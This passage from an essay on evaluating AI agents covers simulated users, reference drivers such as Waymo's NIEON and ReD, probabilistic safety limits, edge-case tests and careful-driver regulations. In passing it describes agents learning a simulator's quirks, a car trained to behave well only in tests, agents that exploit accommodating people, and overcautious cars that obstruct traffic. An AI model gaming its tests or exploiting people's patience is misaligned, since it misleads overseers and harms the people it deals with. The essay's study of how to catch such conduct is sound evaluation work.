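Defenders of simulation can accept all of this and still argue that developers need simulated users. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change has raised an agent's success rate from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level, the developer needs nearly 1,500 separate conversations with each version, so comparing ten versions would take about 15,000. Simulated users can supply these conversations cheaply and repeat the same tasks after every change. They can also test early versions that might delete files or insult people, without exposing real people to that harm.

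More conversations reduce random error but not the simulator's bias. With 1,500 conversations, the random error in a success rate is about 2.5 percentage points either way, while the most biased simulator in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study overstated the success rate with human users by 14 points. A simulator that overstates every agent version's success rate equally can still be used to pick the best version. It may rank them wrongly when one version depends more than another on users who give complete information.

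Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This seems the right use for simulators. An agent that often fails with a patient, well-organised simulated customer probably isn't ready for real ones, but success with that customer is much weaker evidence that the agent is ready.

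Developers also need to know whether a simulator is good enough for screening, and the usual checks are unreliable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of the faults. None caught the favouritism, which distorts a ranking of agents. Their combined scores were also higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

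Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own checks caught all ten, though they had designed the checks with these weaknesses in mind. Some of their measures could still mislead. For example, their normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so a fault that cut conversations short brought the average length closer to that of real conversations. They also compared six simulators with 351 real working sessions, and the simulator that behaved most like people was not the one that best reproduced people's ranking of the agents. A developer choosing a simulator for screening should therefore check its rankings against people's.

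That check works only if the agents haven't trained with the simulator. If they have, a rising score may mean they have learned its quirks, as Suh and colleagues' assistant did. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by building the practice partner and the test partner from separate recordings, and the Hanabi challenge avoids it by limiting each team to one run. Developers who train agents with simulated customers also need to keep the training and test simulators separate, and they still need people for the final test.

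## Checking an agent's conduct against a standard

Testing an agent with people still produces an average score, which can hide rare but dangerous behaviour. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one encounter in a thousand and treats people well in the rest. A test of 300 encounters has a 74% chance of missing the fault, but a fleet with a million encounters a month will repeat it about a thousand times a month. An agent can also offset its bad treatment of a few people in the average score by being quick with everyone else.

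A developer or regulator needs something more specific than a score to verify an agent's conduct. They can compare the agent with a careful person, prove a limit on its risk, or put it in awkward situations where the right action is obvious.

### Comparing a car with an attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with an imaginary driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* defines this driver as someone who is not sleepy or drunk and is looking at the road ahead when danger arises. No real driver is always in that state, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver.

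Waymo had to work out how quickly such a driver would react. In laboratory studies, people usually wait for a known signal, such as a brake light. On the road, danger can develop gradually, so it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. Waymo starts when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. A driver reacts quickly if the car in front suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly if the surprise builds over several seconds.

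Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied this standard to reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They simulated 16 conflicts in which another road user did something sudden and dangerous, first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON as the driver who had to respond.

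| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

The injury risk that remained with Waymo's software was less than half that with NIEON (7% against 16%), and it was lower in every conflict. That consistency is better evidence than the difference in collisions prevented, which is only two crashes. But the study left out crashes in which another vehicle would have hit the Waymo from behind. Those crashes are the most likely to show that a car brakes for no good reason, as Cruise's cars did.

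The comparison also starts only when the conflict does, and Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON therefore starts from whatever situation the tested car's earlier driving created. If the tested car is following another at 20 metres per second, only 10 metres behind, when the car in front brakes, NIEON also has to respond from 10 metres behind. The tested car can beat NIEON by reacting half a second sooner, even though a careful driver would never have been so close.

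The comparison with NIEON also leaves out good driving that prevents a conflict from arising. Waymo reports that its simulated car prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions this way, without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn.

The 93% figure measures how well the car responds to other people's mistakes, but not its courtesy or whether it obstructs others. A car could routinely push in front of people, or wait at every junction until the road was empty, and still get the same result in these 16 conflicts.

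### A reference driver with human limits

In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, while ReD also models how the driver's expectations change and which evasive action they choose. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research behind it. Their simulated driver repeats these steps:

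1. It judges another car's distance and speed from how big the car looks and how fast it appears to grow. It misses changes too small for a person to see.
2. It imagines many paths the other car could take, favouring those that follow traffic rules. If the car has already started to break a rule, the driver takes further violations more seriously.
3. It works out how badly its current plan could turn out and adds the result to a running total, which represents accumulated surprise.
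4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Until then, it keeps to its current plan.

A good plan avoids collisions and keeps a safety margin, but also holds the car's speed, keeps it in its lane and avoids harsh braking or steering. In one simulation, the driver took 1.4 seconds to respond after the car ahead braked: 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake.

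Schumann and colleagues tuned the model on two kinds of conflict and tested it on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

The model also crashes in the same kinds of situations as people. When an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane at a medium angle, most people in a simulator study hit it, and the model hit it 82% of the time. A version that compared ten times as many plans hit it 52% of the time. In the right-turn conflict, a version that didn't expect others to follow the rules avoided nearly every collision. But it was far too cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for everything the other car could physically do.

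A realistic reference driver is useful for judging whether a careful person could have avoided a particular crash, but it would be too lenient as the only standard. A car that crashed in 80% of the medium-angle encounters would narrowly beat the research model, even though better driving is clearly possible. Waymo also builds both the car and the driver that the car has to beat, though it has released the research code under an academic licence, so outsiders can at least examine the model.

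Schumann and colleagues also assumed that the other car doesn't react to the driver. That is reasonable if the other car is already out of control, but a test built this way can't show whether a car avoids a collision by making someone else brake. Waymo says ReD can also model how a driver anticipates danger, which would cover some of what NIEON leaves out. It also says researchers could extend ReD to interactions between road users.

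### When a promised 1% is not 1%

A developer can instead try to prove that the risk of a collision stays below a threshold, such as the 1% limit for the drone that adjusted its confidence in its predictions. The proof depends on an assumed distribution of human behaviour, so the actual risk may exceed the threshold even if the mathematics is correct.

Suppose a self-driving car predicts the paths of other drivers, who then stray to one side or the other. Of these drivers, 95% are attentive and stray with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The other 5% are distracted and stray with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The developer doesn't know that there are two groups and fits one bell curve to everybody. Its standard deviation is

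√(0.95 × 0.5² + 0.05 × 2²) ≈ 0.66 metres

This is the correct figure for the drivers as a whole. On a bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.58 standard deviations from the middle, so the developer promises a 1% risk if the car stays 1.70 metres from the predicted path. The table compares the promised risk with the actual chance that a driver strays further than the car's distance.

| Promised risk | Distance kept | Actual risk | Actual risk divided by promise |
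|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.70 m | 2.0% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2.18 m | 1.4% | 14 |
| 0.0001% | 3.24 m | 0.5% | about 5,300 |

Stricter guarantees are more misleading. Even the 2.0% figure averages over attentive and distracted drivers. At 1.70 metres, the risk is 0.07% with an attentive driver and 39% with a distracted one, so the guarantee fails worst with the people who are hardest to predict.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick found a similar problem in recordings of German highways (*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, 2021). They made the task easier by telling each model which lane the driver was heading for and testing it only on situations similar to those in its training data. The bell curve was roughly right for thresholds of 1% and above but highly inaccurate below that. Combining several bell curves didn't help at low thresholds. The noisily rational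 model behind the drone reduces to a bell curve in this driving task, so it has the same weakness.

A 1% threshold is far too lenient for a car. Cheng and colleagues calculate that even a 0.1% risk in every ten seconds of driving would allow a safety violation about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers keep this risk below one in ten million and argue that robots in safety-critical jobs should aim for one in 100 million.

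A developer who counts how often drivers stray by each distance, instead of using the bell curve, needs about a million recordings to see a one-in-a-million event even once, and many more to estimate its probability well. Cheng and colleagues project that estimating probabilities as low as one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

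Even a reliable estimate might not be usable. Under the fitted bell curve, a car had a nominal risk of about one in ten million of leaving the predicted area, but that area already spread into the neighbouring lanes. A planner that kept out of it would struggle to drive alongside anyone, which is the freezing robot problem again. Backup systems don't solve this either, because two prediction programs are likely to miss the same surprising driver, even though two sensors may fail independently.

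Cheng and colleagues suggest proving that each side keeps to a *contract*, a set of rules about how road users may behave. For example, a car must not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. Like the distance rules of responsibility-sensitive safety, a contract is easier to verify than a probability, because an inspector can check whether the car followed the rules. A contract doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt, because a driver looking at a phone may break it without meaning to.

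### Edge cases written by hand

Software engineers usually check a program with *unit tests*, which give it awkward inputs and check the results, instead of proving that it works for every possible input. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, did the same for agents in the Overcooked kitchens. They had first tried testing the agents with real people, but people varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples.

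The researchers wrote ten kinds of test for four new kitchens. Some begin with an unusual situation, such as a finished soup left on a counter, which the agent should deliver. Others involve a stubborn partner, such as one who insists on carrying soup along the path where the agent is standing, and the agent should move out of the way. The rest require the agent to notice over time that its partner has stopped playing or is acting at random, and to take over the partner's jobs. The researchers varied the starting positions in each test, ran it 50 times and recorded how often the agent succeeded.

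None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. When agents began their training games from moments in recorded human games, their test scores rose, but their average reward with simulated people stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust.

An agent can pass the tests without having the ability they are meant to measure. A hand-programmed planner scored 75% on those meant to require memory, although it remembered almost nothing about its partner. It could probably pass many of them just by doing whichever job needed doing.

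Fifty runs are also too few for dangerous situations, because an agent that passes all 50 could still fail about 6% of the time. Knott and colleagues accept that even a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent robust, since nobody can think of every edge case. Searching for edge cases by computer is also hard, because a program that controls the partner can make the team fail by keeping the partner at the serving point forever, which doesn't expose a flaw in the agent.

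The researchers also discarded situations without one clearly correct action. For example, the agent should fetch an onion if its partner is holding a dish, but either job may be right when the partner's hands are empty. These unclear cases matter most for people who are hard to model. Knott and colleagues suggest that in these cases, any of several reasonable actions should be accepted. That seems right, but the developer then has to decide which actions are reasonable.

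### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have faced the same problem with driverless cars, and they use a good human driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for authorised cars. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without the cars. According to the British government's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

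The UK government published ten draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the draft, a car should anticipate hazards, behave in ways other road users understand, and take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision. It should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, which an average crash rate could hide. None of the ten principles mentions holding up traffic, though the cars must follow the Highway Code, which may partly cover it.

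*Automated vehicles* argues that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When the government asked for a definition, people gave no clear one and instead described behaviours such as smooth control and noticing hazards early. Some wanted a higher standard, but one respondent warned that people might drive more aggressively around cars that seemed too cautious.

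The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce reliable statistics soon, and crash figures are available only after the government has authorised a car. The government proposes to judge behaviour before authorisation and review the whole fleet's performance every year. Doing both is sensible because good behaviour in a test may not lead to fewer injuries on the road.

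A UN forum adopted similar rules on June 24, 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in *Automated vehicles*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, record safety data in each car, and keep monitoring performance on the road. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules.

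The UN standard leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, summarises draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They may use different approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any one is better. A British proposal listed in the same entry mentions both comparisons with a reference driver and assessments of behaviour. One company could therefore rely on something like ReD while another passes a kind of driving test, and their cars might treat the same hesitant pedestrian quite differently.

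Unlike the British principles, the UN rules deal with obstruction directly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes draft guidance on a provision about unreasonable disruption to traffic. Regulators will need it because a car that hardly moves could meet almost any safety standard.

Authorities have begun to define a careful driver more concretely. *Automated vehicles* reports that, for one kind of automated driving system, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. British authorities have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human learners. An examiner can notice hesitation or pushiness that never leads to a crash, but sees only a small sample of situations and can't tell from one drive why a car waited or went first.

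### Telling caution, deference and exploitation apart

Suppose two cars each merge in front of a hundred drivers. Half the drivers brake if a car pushes in, and the other half never do. The first car waits four seconds for every driver. The second pushes in front of those who brake and waits eight seconds for the rest. Both have an average delay of four seconds and no crashes, but the second has made 50 drivers brake.

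Splitting the results by type of driver would show the difference but not its cause. Perhaps those 50 drivers slowed down first to offer the car a gap, which it took. To find the cause, the tester needs to know who acted first and how much time each driver lost compared with driving undisturbed.

Paired tests would give better evidence. The tester runs the same encounter twice and changes only one thing about the person. The table shows what to expect from three simplified cars. The cautious car's only goal is to avoid a collision, the deferential car does what the other driver wants when that is safe, and the exploitative car's goal is to save time without crashing.

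| What the tester changes | Cautious car | Deferential car | Exploitative car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver weaves before the encounter | Leaves more room | Changes little | Leaves more room |
| The driver signals "after you" instead of "me first" | Changes little | Goes instead of waiting | Goes in both cases if it expects the driver to back down |
| The driver has just braked for another car that pushed in | Still waits its turn | Still waits its turn | Pushes in |

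The first test can't distinguish caution from exploitation, since an exploitative car also avoids drivers it can't count on to brake. Developers could easily mistake that avoidance for concern about safety. The third test separates caution from exploitation because the driver has become easier to take advantage of but still has the same right to go first. A real car may be both cautious and exploitative, leaving room for erratic drivers but pushing in front of accommodating ones, and an average would show neither trait.

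The same method works for agents that don't drive. A tester could give a purchasing agent two suppliers with identical goods and costs, one of whom always accepts late changes while the other objects. If the agent imposes more changes on the supplier who accepts them, it is exploiting that person's patience. To test deference, the tester could have the client choose the more expensive of two suitable products and confirm the choice, then see whether the agent orders it. To test caution, the tester could give the agent the same ambiguous request to delete files, once with a backup and once without.

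These tests need far fewer encounters than a comparison of crash rates, because every encounter provides a measurement. Suppose the time a driver loses varies with a standard deviation of two seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-second difference between two versions of an encounter, the tester needs about 63 runs of each. That many runs is practical on a closed track with trained drivers following a script. The tests would still miss a fault that appears once in a thousand encounters, so they can't replace monitoring on the road.

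The partner also has to respond to the agent. If a simulated driver never brakes, the test can't show whether a car would exploit a driver who does, and if the simulated driver always gives way politely, pushing in may look harmless. The tester should keep some scripts secret, for the same reason that the Hanabi challenge allows each team only one run. Otherwise a developer could train a car to wait its turn in the test but still let it push in everywhere else.
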